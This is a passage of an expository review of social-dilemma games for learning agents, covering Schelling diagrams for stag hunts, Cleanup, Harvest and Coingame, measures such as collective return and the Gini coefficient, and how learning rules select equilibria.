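In Huang and colleagues' *Markov Stag-Hunt*, four agents have 30 steps to hunt. Each agent can stay still, move in one of four directions, or hunt prey in its own cell. Walls and obstacles block movement. The rewards are 1 for a hare and 10 for a stag, as in the earlier four-hunter game. Catching a stag takes at least two agents hunting in its cell at the same time. After a catch, the prey and its hunters leave the game, so each agent can make only one catch.

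The hand-written cooperator hunts the nearest stag, and the defector hunts the nearest hare. Both versions of the game have four hares. One version has one stag, and the other has two stags and ends five steps after the first catch of any kind.

With one stag, the ideal payoffs are the same as in that game, with C = 0, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and D = 1 throughout. But on the grid, the hunters may not share the stag equally. If three agents hunt it and two reach it first, those two can earn 5 each while the third gets nothing. The average is still 3.33, so the diagram looks the same as it would if all three had shared equally. Huang and colleagues point out that with more than two cooperators, each one risks missing the hunt.

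With a second stag, four hunters who coordinate perfectly form two pairs and earn 5 each, instead of sharing one stag and earning 2.5 each. Three hunters still average only 3.33, because one of them has no partner for the second stag. The ideal curve therefore rises, falls and rises again.

Huang and colleagues instead report that a cooperator's income in the two-stag game increases with the number of cooperators. The rule for choosing a stag may explain this. Suppose each hunter goes to the nearest stag and waits there, and either stag is equally likely to be the nearest. Two hunters then choose the same stag only half the time, so they earn an average of 2.5 each. Among three hunters, at least two must choose the same stag, so the average is 3.33. Four hunters form two pairs three times out of eight and otherwise catch only one stag, so the average is 3.44.

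| Others who hunt stag (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stag | 0 | 5 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| Two stags, perfect coordination | 0 | 5 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Two stags, each hunter goes to the nearest | 0 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 3.44 |

The last row rises throughout, as in the published description, but it is only an approximation. Hunters who miss the first stag might reach the second in time, which would raise the last figure, while a second pair that arrives more than five steps after the first catch would earn nothing. The reference agent averaged 3.42 when its three partners always hunted stag. This is close to 3.44, but the agreement may be partly luck, because that agent could learn to choose its stag better than the hand-written rule does.

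The five-step countdown also lets hare hunters affect the stag hunters, which they cannot do in the version with one stag. In the version with two stags, the first hare caught starts the countdown, so quick hare hunters can end the game before the stag hunters meet. This is likely to happen sooner when more agents hunt hare, which is another reason for a cooperator's income to rise with x.

Hunting hare is also less safe in the two-stag game. With three partners that always hunted hare, the reference agent averaged 0.70 there, compared with 0.93 in the one-stag game. It sometimes caught nothing, although Huang and colleagues describe hare hunting as a strategy with a guaranteed reward.

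Huang and colleagues conclude that hunting stag is less risky with two stags. By the calculation above, this is true when all three other players hunt stag, since a hunter's expected payoff is 3.44 with two stags and 2.5 with one. It is not true when just one other player hunts stag. The expected payoff is then 2.5 with two stags and 5 with one, because two hunters who cannot talk may wait at different stags.

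Kong and colleagues' Sequential Stag-Hunt, played on an 8×8 grid, also has two stags and a 30-step limit, but they do not mention a countdown in their rules.

### Cleanup, Harvest and Coingame

Many studies of learning agents use two other games, which Hughes and colleagues tested with groups of five. In both games, an apple gives a reward of 1, and an agent can give up 1 to make another agent lose 50.

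In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field, and waste keeps appearing in a river some distance away. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each episode begins just above that level, so no agent can eat until one cleans the river. While an agent is at the river, the others can stay in the field and eat the apples that grow because of its cleaning.

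In *Harvest*, apples grow back only near other apples. At each time step, an empty spot has a 5 percent chance of regrowing if there are at least three apples within two steps of it, 2 percent if there are two, and 0.5 percent if there is one. The average waits are 20, 50 and 200 steps. With no apples nearby, the spot stays empty until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Cooperating means leaving apples alone in sparse areas, and a defector can eat what a cooperator leaves.

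Hughes and colleagues call both games *intertemporal* dilemmas because defecting always gives the highest reward in the short run and the damage appears later. The Schelling diagram doesn't show this delay, since it plots rewards summed over the whole episode. An agent that learns by trial and error may find it hard to connect an apple it takes now with the bare ground it finds hundreds of steps later.

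Kong and colleagues made Cleanup smaller, with four agents on an 8×8 grid for 100 steps. They also removed the beams, so an agent has to walk onto waste to clean it and cannot fine anyone. They then drew diagrams for four games and sorted them by motive:

| Game | Fear | Greed | Two-player counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Stag-Hunt | Yes | No | Stag hunt |
| Sequential Snowdrift Game | No | Yes | Snowdrift game |
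| Cleanup | No | Yes | Snowdrift game |
| Coingame | Yes | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma |

Cleanup has no fear because an agent whose partners never clean must clean to eat at all. Guo and colleagues' diagram with GPT-6-Luna gives the same result for their version of the game.

*Coingame* has two agents, one red and one blue, on a 5×5 grid that contains one coin at a time. An agent earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. After each pickup, a new coin of random colour appears somewhere else. A cooperator collects only coins of its own colour, while a defector collects coins of both colours.

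A simple calculation shows why this is a prisoner's dilemma. Consider one red coin and one blue coin, and suppose that two agents who both want a coin are equally likely to get it. Two cooperators earn 1 each. Two defectors collect one coin each on average, but each also loses an average of 1 because the other sometimes takes its coin, so they earn 0. If only one agent defects, it gets its own coin and, half the time, its partner's, for an average of 1.5. The cooperator gets its own coin half the time and loses 2 the other half, for an average of −0.5. The game therefore has both greed (1.5 > 1) and fear (0 > −0.5). The calculation ignores the time agents spend walking, which also affects how many coins they can collect in a 100-step episode.

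### Does the diagram describe the game or the policies?

The main objection to these diagrams is that their curves depend on which policies the researchers chose. The rules of a single-choice game specify the two actions, but a grid game allows an enormous number of policies, and the diagram shows what happens with only two of them.

Perolat and colleagues give direct evidence that this matters. They drew diagrams for the same game after 500 and after 3,000 episodes of training, again comparing agents that fired a beam with agents that did not. In their game, a hit removes an agent for 25 steps, during which it cannot eat apples.

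After 500 episodes, each agent that switched from firing to not firing made all the others worse off. Firing therefore helped the others, although it looks aggressive. By 3,000 episodes, the rules were the same but the agents had learned to behave differently, and firing earned a higher reward at every point on the diagram. Once more than five agents held their fire, one more peaceful agent helped those who fired and hurt those who did not, just as a driver who switches between Schelling's two congested roads helps those on the road he leaves and hurts those on the road he joins.

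The choice of policy can even decide whether a game counts as a dilemma. In one experiment with Cleanup, Kong and colleagues use a hand-written cooperator that always cleans. This agent never eats, so its payoff is 0 whatever the others do. A group of these cooperators earns no more than a group of defectors, so the first condition for a social dilemma fails. Cleanup is a dilemma only if cooperators clean part of the time and eat the rest of the time.

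A diagram with only two policies may also leave out good outcomes that need a third. In Markov Snowdrift, the diagram includes only agents that remove every drift they can and agents that remove none. Under a third policy, each agent clears certain drifts and leaves the rest to others. An agent that neglected one of its drifts would save 4 and lose 6, so this division of labour is an equilibrium. If two agents clear two drifts each and the other two clear one each, they earn 28, 28, 32 and 32, which is far more equal than the 12, 36, 36 and 36 of the equilibria on the diagram.

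Hughes and colleagues apply the term "sequential social dilemma" to a game together with its two sets of policies, not to the game alone. A diagram therefore proves only that the game contains a dilemma between those policies. A researcher who is free to choose any two policies could make many games look like dilemmas by choosing a bad way to defect or a foolish way to cooperate.

A better reply is to test whether the chosen policies are good. If an agent trained with the same partners cannot beat either policy, the diagram probably describes the agent's real choice. Huang and colleagues run this kind of test with their reference agent, and Markov Snowdrift passes at both ends. In this case we can get the same result without the experiment. With three partners that never remove a drift, each removal earns an agent 6 − 4 = 2, so no policy can earn more than 12. With three partners that remove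 them all, no policy can earn more than 36. The test doesn't solve the problem of the missing equilibria, because it keeps the partners' policies fixed.

In the one-stag game, the reference agent averaged 2.73 with three stag hunters, slightly above the ideal curve's C(3) of 2.5, perhaps because it learned to reach the stag before some of the others. The difference is small compared with the gap between 2.5 and a hare's value of 1, so stag is still clearly the better choice at that end of the diagram.

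Researchers can also draw several diagrams of the same game, each with a different pair of policies, as Perolat and colleagues did in their appendix. If fear or greed appears in all of them, it is more likely to come from the game's rules than from the choice of policies.

Even a reliable diagram doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. Leibo and colleagues compared Gathering with a game called Wolfpack, in which two wolves earn more if they are close together when one catches the prey. Both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. But defecting is harder to learn in Gathering, because an agent must aim at a moving rival, while cooperating is harder to learn in Wolfpack, because the wolves have to coordinate. Learning agents can therefore behave differently in two games with the same curves.

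### Suites of games

Researchers now often take their games from a shared collection, or *suite*, which makes results easier to compare. Melting Pot, which Leibo and others introduced in 2021, offers a wide range of social situations and includes versions of Cleanup and Harvest. SocialJax (2026) reimplements widely used dilemmas in JAX, a programming library that can run many copies of a game quickly in parallel. JaxMARL, a more general library, includes a version of Coingame.

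Guo and colleagues, three of whom also worked on SocialJax, argue that these suites don't test whether agents can work out unfamiliar rules. Their suite, OpenSocialJax, therefore hides some of the rules of Cleanup and Harvest and changes them, along with the map, from one episode to the next. In its version of Cleanup, an agent must pick up two tools in the right order to make something that cleans, and there are 57,657,600 possible sets of recipes. Its version of Harvest has 60,466,176 possible sets of rules for what apples are worth and how fast they grow back.

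Each combination of map and rules is a separate game with its own Schelling diagram. Guo and colleagues' definition therefore gives C and D separate values for each combination, but their measured curves average over three combinations for each mixture of agents. Such an average can show greed even if one of the three games has none, and it is weak evidence about the millions of combinations that nobody has run.

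## Measuring success when full cooperation is not the best outcome

The *cooperation rate*, the share of agents who cooperate, can be a misleading measure of how well trained agents do in a stag hunt or a snowdrift game. It works well for the banker's doubled pot, where each extra contributor raises the four players' total payoff by 4. But in the four-hunter and four-driver games, a group can cooperate more and earn the same total or less.

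### Finding the group's total

A Schelling diagram shows what one player earns, but we can also use it to find what the whole group earns. If k of the N players cooperate, the cooperators earn C(k−1) each and the defectors earn D(k) each, so the total payoff is:

k·C(k−1) + (N−k)·D(k)

In the one-shot hunt with a stag worth 10 and hares worth 1, two stag hunters earn C(1) = 5 each and the two hare hunters earn D(2) = 1 each, for a total of 12. In the snowdrift game with a benefit of 6 and a shared cost of 4, a lone shoveller earns C(0) = 2 and the other three earn D(1) = 6 each, for a total of 20.

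| Players who cooperate (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, total payoff | 4 | 3 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Snowdrift game, total payoff | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The group earns more when two players hunt stag than when four do, because the third and fourth hunters add nothing to the catch and each give up a hare. In the snowdrift game, the group earns the same whether one driver shovels or four do, because clearing the road is worth 6 to each driver and takes 4 units of work in total, however many people share it.

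The total payoff in this stag hunt is highest when two players hunt the stag, but that outcome is not an equilibrium. A hare hunter who joins them gains 2.33, going from 1 to 3.33, while the original two each drop from 5 to 3.33 and lose 3.33 between them. The last hare hunter then gains 1.5 by joining too, so all four players hunt the stag and earn 2.5 each. If the game were repeated and two pairs took turns hunting the stag, each player would average 3, more than under full cooperation.

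The best number of cooperators depends on the game's details. If there were a second stag and the hunters coordinated perfectly, four stag hunters would earn 20 in total, and full cooperation would be best. In Perolat and colleagues' apple-gathering game, the average payoff of all agents late in training was highest when seven of them never fired their beams. But each agent always got a higher payoff by firing, so the equilibrium was for everyone to fire.

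### What the cooperation rate hides

In the snowdrift game, the cooperation rate can rise from 25 to 100 percent without changing the players' total payoff. In the stag hunt, a rise from 50 to 100 percent lowers the total payoff by 2.

An average cooperation rate also does not show how well the players coordinate. If the four drivers follow a rota so that exactly one shovels each time, the cooperation rate is 25 percent and the total is always 20. If they instead randomise as in the mixed equilibrium, the rate is almost the same, about 22 percent. But 37 percent of the time nobody shovels, and the average total is only about 12.5.

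In games that last many steps, researchers also have to decide what to count as cooperation. Du and colleagues list measures such as the amount of waste agents clear in Cleanup and the proportion of the coins they collect in Coingame that are their own colour. Many of the measures apply to only one task. Du and colleagues found little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness in the methods they reviewed, but they did find agreement that the group's total reward is important.

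### Collective return

An agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards over an episode, and the *collective return* is the sum of all the agents' returns. Some papers divide it by the number of agents. Perolat and colleagues divide it by the number of time steps and call the result efficiency. These choices don't affect comparisons between groups of the same size playing for the same length of time.

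The collective return measures what the group achieved, but not who did the work or who got the rewards. Huang and colleagues report that agents using their algorithm came close to the best possible average of 30 in Markov Snowdrift, and take this as a sign that the agents are highly inclined to cooperate. But the average is 30 whenever the group removes all six drifts, even if one agent does all the work.

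The collective return also doesn't show how the group earned its rewards, so Perolat and colleagues added measures of *sustainability* and *peace*. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. A group that strips the orchard early scores low, but a group can score very high by eating a single apple near the end. Peace is the average number of agents not in time-out. A less peaceful group can be more successful. In their experiment, peace fell late in training while efficiency and sustainability rose, because agents in time-out couldn't pick apples and the orchard had time to recover.

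### A focal agent's return

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) tests how agents do with partners they have never met. It puts the agents being tested, called *focal* agents, into a game with a background population of already trained bots. The main score is the average return of the focal agents alone.

This score leaves out how the focal agents affect everyone else's payoffs. Suppose a focal agent joins three partners in the four-hunter game, two who always hunt stag and one who always hunts hare. The focal agent earns 3.33 by hunting stag and 1 by hunting hare, but hunting stag lowers the group's total from 12 to 11. With three drivers who always shovel, a focal driver scores 6 by staying in the car and 5 by helping. Free-riding therefore raises the score, although in this case it does not lower the group's total.

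Agapiou and colleagues chose the focal return partly because the collective return is useless in some of their games. For example, it is always zero when one player's gain is always another's loss. They also suggest measuring the background population's average return, and how unequal its returns are, to find out whether the focal agents harm others.

### Normalised return

Returns in different games have different scales, so researchers often convert them to a score between 0 and 1:

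(return − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound)

The score depends on the bounds. If an agent earns 9 and the upper bound is 12, its score is 0.75 with a lower bound of 0 but 0.5 with a lower bound of 6. Huang and colleagues use their long-trained reference agent as the upper bound, and the worst of the other algorithms or a random policy as the lower bound. Adding a worse algorithm to the comparison could therefore raise every other algorithm's score.

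A higher normalised score can also go with a much lower return. In Markov Snowdrift, Huang and colleagues' algorithm scored 0.55 with three defectors, where an agent can earn at most 12, and 0.48 with three cooperators, where it can earn at most 36. With three cooperators, even an agent that removed every drift itself would earn 12, so a score of 0.48 means a return of at least 23.5. The scores measure how close the algorithm came to a good response in each case, so we can't compare them as amounts of reward.

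In Melting Pot 2.0, the bounds usually come from a random agent and an "exploiter" trained directly on the test. Agapiou and colleagues warn that this sometimes fails. In several tests, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. In one cooking game, the random agent did best because it stayed out of the way of competent partners. In their version of Coingame, the random agent lost so heavily that every trained algorithm seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate.

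Researchers still use these scores. *Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses entries to a Melting Pot competition using focal returns from 51 tests, normalised with the Melting Pot 2.0 range.

### The Gini coefficient

The *Gini coefficient* measures how unequal the agents' returns are. If R_i is agent i's return, it is:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2N Σ_i R_i)

The Gini coefficient, G, is the average gap between the returns of two agents drawn at random with replacement, divided by twice the average return. It is 0 when everyone earns the same. When one of N agents earns everything, it is (N − 1)/N, or 0.75 for four agents. Many papers report *equality*, which is 1 − G.

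| Players who cooperate (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, Gini | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Snowdrift game, Gini | Undefined | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the snowdrift game, the Gini coefficient distinguishes outcomes that have the same total. In the stag hunt, the outcome with the best total is the most unequal, while four hare hunters are perfectly equal but earn only 4 in total. Because the coefficient doesn't measure how much a team earns, Guo and colleagues plot each team's average return against it. They also caution that the coefficient is less reliable when a team eats few apples.

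The Gini coefficient also depends on the period over which it is measured. If four drivers take turns shovelling, it is 0.15 in each round but 0 over four rounds, since each driver has then earned a total of 20.

Negative payoffs make the Gini coefficient hard to interpret. When only one player contributes to the banker's doubled pot, that player loses 2 and the other three gain 2 each, which gives a coefficient of 0.75. The coefficient is also 0.75 when one player earns 4 and the others earn nothing.

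### The effective number of contributors

The Gini coefficient is usually applied to rewards, so it doesn't directly measure who does the work. For that, Guo and colleagues use the *effective number* of cleaners in their version of Cleanup. If s_i is agent i's share of all the waste the team clears, the effective number is:

1 / Σ_i s_i²

The effective number of cleaners is 5 if five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does all the cleaning. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, their squares add up to 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.52, so the effective number is 1/0.52, or about 1.9. Four agents did some cleaning, but the work was about as concentrated as if two had shared it equally.

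The answer depends on what counts as work. In Guo and colleagues' game, agents must lighten dark waste to medium and then to light before they can clear it, but their measure counts only the clearing. In one trial, an agent saw one teammate lighten dark waste 4 times, a second lighten medium waste 11 times, and a third clear light waste 12 times. The effective number for these three is 2.6 if we count all 27 steps, but 1 if we count only cleared waste, even though the third agent depended on the other two.

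### Free-riding or division of labour?

The effective number of contributors may fall because some agents are free-riding or because the team has found a better way to divide the work. It depends only on each agent's share of the work, so to distinguish these cases we also need to know how much work the team did in total.

Suppose five agents begin by clearing 10 pieces of waste each, and three of them then stop:

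| | Waste cleared by each agent | Effective number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Division of labour | 25, 25, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 50 |
| Free-riding | 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 20 |

In the second row, two agents have taken over all the cleaning, perhaps because they no longer waste time walking between the river and the orchard. In the third row, nobody has taken over the work of the agents who stopped cleaning.

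Guo and colleagues apply this test by comparing total cleaning in the second and fifth trials of each episode. They leave out the first trial, when agents are still learning how to make cleaning tools. They also check returns, because a team might clean less simply because less cleaning is needed. If neither cleaning nor returns fall, the pattern fits specialisation, and if both fall, it fits free-riding. Six of the eight language models they tested fitted one of these patterns. Of the other two, one cleaned only slightly less but earned less, and the other cleaned more as it learned the tools.

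Total work shows whether the group suffers when some agents stop contributing, but not whether the arrangement is fair. A lone shoveller clears the same road as four, so total work shows no loss when the other three stop, even though they benefit from work they avoided. In Cleanup, agents that don't clean can at least use the time to pick apples. Kong and colleagues describe a team in which one agent did all the cleaning and the other three only harvested. They argue that the harvesters were not free-riding, because the team needed both jobs.

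The cleaner in that team collected no apples, but the agents could give each other part of their rewards, and the harvesters gave the cleaner the most. Kong and colleagues report an equality of 0.802 for the team, which apparently includes the gifts, because equality can't exceed 0.75 if one of four agents receives nothing. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward had a higher collective return but a lower equality, 0.496, and only two of the four received any reward.

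## What agents learn when they are trained together

A Schelling diagram shows which choice has the higher payoff, but a reinforcement learner doesn't look up its best response. The policy it learns depends on its initial policy and on what the other learners do during training.

### A simple learning rule

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p. Let C̄ and D̄ be its average payoffs from cooperating and defecting, given how often the others currently cooperate. Its average payoff overall is pC̄ + (1 − p)D̄. In a simple learning rule, p grows at a rate proportional to p itself and to the amount by which cooperating beats this overall average:

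rate of change of p = p(C̄ − pC̄ − (1 − p)D̄) = p(1 − p)(C̄ − D̄)

The probability of cooperating therefore rises when C̄ is above D̄ and falls when C̄ is below D̄. Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to model populations in which the more successful type spreads. *Multi-agent learning dynamics* (Bloembergen, 2015) builds on a proof that the same equation predicts the average behaviour of some simple reinforcement learners.

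The factor p(1 − p) makes learning slow when an agent almost always does the same thing, because it rarely tries the alternative. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters to raise the expected reward, slow down even more. If a single parameter sets p through the usual S-shaped function, p changes at a rate proportional to the square of p(1 − p). The direction of change still depends only on whether C̄ or D̄ is larger.

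### Which hunters learn to hunt stag

With two hunters and the payoffs R = 5, S = 0 and T = P = 1, a partner who hunts stag with probability q gives C̄ = 5q and D̄ = 1. A hunter therefore becomes more likely to hunt stag when q is above 0.2. This threshold is the same as the cutoff belief p*, but the hunters don't need to hold any beliefs because they learn from the rewards that their partner's actual behaviour produces.

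If both hunters start above 0.2, each makes stag more rewarding for the other and both end up always hunting stag. If both start below, both end up hunting hare. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on who changes faster. Dividing one hunter's equation by the other's and integrating gives the boundary between the two outcomes:

p(1 − p)⁴ = q(1 − q)⁴

If one hunter starts at 0.1, for example, the other must start above about 0.33 for the pair to reach stag. The set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is its *basin of attraction*. If every pair of starting probabilities is equally likely, the basins have these sizes:

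| Two-player game | p* | Starting points that lead to stag |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs 5, 0, 1, 1 | 0.20 | 89% |
| Standard stag hunt | 0.50 | 50% |
| Skyrms's stag hunt | 0.75 | 16% |

For these learners, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction, so they reach it from a larger set of starting points. Payoff dominance does not affect the size of the basin, except through the payoffs that also determine p*.

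### Who ends up shovelling

In the two-driver snowdrift game with a benefit of 6 and a labour cost of 4, the average payoff from shovelling minus that from staying in the car is 2 − 4q, where q is the probability that the other driver shovels. Each driver therefore shovels more often if the other shovels less than half the time.

Suppose one driver starts with a 0.6 probability of shovelling and the other with 0.4. The gap is 0.4 for the first driver and −0.4 for the second, so their probabilities move further apart. Whichever driver starts out more likely to shovel ends up always shovelling and earns 2, while the other never shovels and earns 6.

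The result is different if both drivers use the same policy, as in self-play with one shared network. Then q always equals p, the rule becomes p(1 − p)(2 − 4p), and p settles at one half. Both drivers now average 3, but the road stays blocked a quarter of the time. When two drivers settle into opposite roles, the average across the pair is 4. With four drivers, a shared policy settles at the mixed equilibrium of 0.22, where nobody shovels 37 percent of the time. Separate learners can instead settle so that one driver always shovels.

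Sharing a policy does less harm when the agents see different things. On a grid, a single policy could make the agent nearest a snowdrift remove it, but in a one-shot game with identical players, nothing distinguishes the agents.

### Learning from the best of several tries

A stag hunter's early failures may show only that its partner hasn't yet learned to hunt stag. *Lenient* learners therefore ignore some of their low rewards. Bloembergen, Kaisers and Tuyls (2011) tested this idea with Q-learning in *Empirical and Theoretical Support for Lenient Learning*. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Their lenient version collects several rewards for an action, then updates its estimate using only the highest.

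Their stag hunt has R = 1, S = 0 and T = P = 2/3, so p* is 2/3 and hare is risk dominant. If a lenient hunter collects κ rewards before each update, at least one is a successful hunt with probability 1 − (1 − q)^κ. The hunter therefore treats this as the value of hunting stag, and compares it with 2/3. We can use this to work out how often the partner must hunt stag for stag to look better:

| Rewards collected per update (κ) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
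|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for hunting stag | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Bloembergen and colleagues plotted the learning paths of lenient and ordinary agents and found that lenient pairs reached stag from more starting points. They also had to fix the original lenient algorithm, whose behaviour depended on its initial estimates and did not match the theory. An agent updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action, so its estimates for rare actions lag behind. Their version removed the problem by making larger updates for rarer actions.

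Leniency works by making the agent overestimate its present payoffs. With κ = 5 and a partner who hunts stag 30 percent of the time, a hunter values stag at 0.83 when it earns 0.3 on average. If the partner is also learning, this overestimate can lead both agents to hunt stag, which raises the actual payoff. A hunter whose partner never changes keeps hunting stag for the low payoff.

In the snowdrift game, the same optimism encourages free-riding, because the best outcome of staying in the car is that the other driver does all the work. With κ = 5, two drivers who share a lenient policy would settle at each shovelling only 13 percent of the time, and the road would stay blocked 76 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. Bloembergen and colleagues concluded that leniency is the safe choice for cooperative learning, but that conclusion doesn't extend to every game in which cooperation helps.

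### Recent work on other learning rules

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 show that the payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium learners reach. Letting agents account for each other's learning can change which starting policies lead to each equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction to policy-gradient learning that estimates how an agent's present behaviour will affect its partner's later updates. An agent might then hunt stag at a short-term loss to teach its partner to do the same.

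Pairs of agents started from each point on a 21 × 21 grid of probabilities. Ordinary learners reached stag from 27.0 percent of the points, and learners with the correction from 42.6 percent. Strengthening the correction raised the latter figure to 62.8 percent. Correcting only for the agent's own future learning made no difference, and larger learning steps barely changed the result for ordinary learners, who reached stag from 27.2 percent of the points.

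The results with neural networks were much weaker. In a cooking game that requires coordination, agents that accounted for their partner's learning had the highest average return, but most of it came from one run out of 25. With every method, at least half the runs earned nothing. Shcherbinin and colleagues do not claim that their method scales.

Attitudes to risk also affect whether agents hunt stag. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) examines learners that judge an action by more than its average payoff. One standard way to model risk aversion is to value a gamble at −ln of the average of e^(−payoff), which gives bad outcomes extra weight. With the payoffs 5, 0, 1 and 1, this raises the cutoff for hunting stag from 0.20 to 0.64.

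*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports this kind of effect in a stag hunt played over many steps. Its most risk-averse agents settled on hare, with a team return near 20, while less risk-averse agents hunted stag and earned about 60. When the researchers made a partner behave unreliably, the stag hunters lost much of their return, while the hare hunters kept nearly all of theirs. The paper calls hare risk dominant, but its payoffs of 4, 0, 2 and 2 give a p* of exactly one half, so neither action is risk dominant. With the payoffs balanced, it makes sense that the agents' risk aversion decided the outcome.

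The way agents explore can also favour one equilibrium. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) describes agents that explore less when they are doing well. When exploration is rare and all the agents explore by the same rule, they spend nearly all their time at the approximate equilibria that give the worst-off player the highest payoff. In a two-player stag hunt, that would favour mutual stag hunting, since agents hunting hare would earn less and so explore more. If the agents explore by different rules, learning can favour a different equilibrium.

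*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) makes a more radical change by replacing the average payoff with a likelihood. Its agent plans by treating each action as a hypothesis about its partner, and the payoffs serve as counts of the cooperative acts and defections that the hypothesis predicts. With payoffs of 5, 0, 1 and 1, the stag hypothesis predicts five acts of cooperation and no defections, which has a likelihood proportional to q⁵, where q is the probability that the partner cooperates. The hare hypothesis predicts one of each, with a likelihood of q(1 − q). The agent moves towards stag only if q⁴ is greater than 1 − q, which requires q to be above 0.72, compared with 0.20 for an agent that uses average payoffs.

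If an agent loses 3 by hunting alone and 2 by missing a joint hunt, the boundary moves the other way, from 0.60 to 0.43. The stag hunt still has two stable outcomes under this rule, but which of them has the larger basin changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule even leads to cooperation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe how an agent reasons before it acts, so ordinary reward learners may not behave the same way.

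Finally, learners may behave differently if they keep changing partners. Merrill and McAvoy (2025), in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, trained selfish agents in small repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Earlier studies found that random partners lead to defection unless agents can choose or leave their partners. Merrill and McAvoy found that random encounters could instead help a population escape the poor outcomes of self-play. They attribute this partly to forgiving agents, which keep cooperating after a partner defects and so allow the pair to return to mutual cooperation. Their agents can respond to earlier rounds, which is impossible in a single-choice game.

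### When the stag is hard to catch

On a grid, agents have to learn how to hunt as well as whether to hunt. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses a 5 × 5 grid game with two agents, a stag and two plants. An agent earns 1 for a plant. If both agents step onto the stag together, they earn 5 each, but an agent that does so alone loses points. The stag walks towards the nearest agent, which makes it easy to find. When the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it, because they were unlikely to step onto it together while exploring.

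Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, tested such effects systematically. They adapted the same game so that an episode ends once each agent has received one reward. Agents earn 25 each for catching the stag together and 2 for a plant, and lose 1 for being gored. The researchers made eight versions by either fixing or randomizing each of three features: the agents' starting positions, the stag's starting position and the stag's movement. A stag with "fixed" movement always approached the nearest agent. In each version, they trained five pairs of agents for four million steps with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method.

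A pair can earn 50 in total from the stag and 4 from plants. In five versions, the pairs came to earn well over 4, though not consistently 50. In the other three, they almost always settled for plants. Yasir and colleagues conclude that more complex environments push learners towards the risk-dominant equilibrium.

The payoffs do not support the last part of this conclusion. With rewards of 25, −1, 2 and 2, p* is 3/26, or about 0.12, so stag is risk dominant. Yasir and colleagues measured the payoffs of trained stag hunters and plant gatherers in the three difficult versions, which give p* between 0.10 and 0.19. Under the simple learning rule, nearly all starting points should have led to stag.

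A likelier explanation is that untrained agents rarely catch anything together. An agent that steps onto the stag earns 25 if its partner is there and loses 1 if not. Unless the partner is there at least 12 percent of the time, the agent will learn to prefer plants, even if its partner would also like to hunt. In all three difficult versions, the stag wandered at random, so the agents could not wait for it to come to them.

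Two other experiments in the paper fit this explanation. Yasir and colleagues first trained agents in a version where plants were worth nothing and every step reduced the reward by 0.5, then moved them to the original game. These agents kept hunting stag and earned far more than 4. The researchers also trained a single controller to move both agents and maximise their combined reward. It failed in the same three versions, even though it had no partner to mistrust.

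"Complexity" is also too broad a name for the cause. One of the difficult versions had only one random element, the stag's movement, yet agents coped with a version in which both starting positions were random. They even coped with a randomly moving stag when its starting position was random and theirs were fixed. Yasir and colleagues tried further tuning and twelve times as many training iterations in the difficult versions without success, but practice in an easier game did help.

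### Sharing rewards

Researchers can also change what the agents are trying to maximise. If all N players share their rewards equally, each receives one Nth of the group's total. An agent then gains by cooperating only if doing so raises the total. Dividing the totals from the previous section by four gives new diagrams for the four-driver snowdrift game and the four-hunter game with one stag:

| Others who cooperate (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
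|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift, C(x) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Snowdrift, D(x) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Stag hunt, C(x) | 0.75 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Stag hunt, D(x) | 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 2.75 |

Greed disappears from the snowdrift game, since a driver who expects someone else to shovel earns 5 either way and so has no reason to prefer shovelling or not. Any group of one or more shovellers is therefore an equilibrium. The drivers now want the same outcome, but they still have to settle who shovels.

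In the stag hunt, sharing rewards reduces fear but adds greed. A player who hunts stag alone now loses 0.25 instead of 1. But when three others hunt stag, a fourth would give up a hare for nothing, so hunting hare is better. All four hunting stag is therefore no longer an equilibrium. The new equilibrium has exactly two players hunting stag, which also gives the highest total reward. Everyone hunting hare remains an equilibrium because a single stag hunter would still lower the total.

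Peysakhovich and Lerer studied agents that give weight α to their partner's reward and 1 − α to their own. For a two-player stag hunt, the cutoff becomes:

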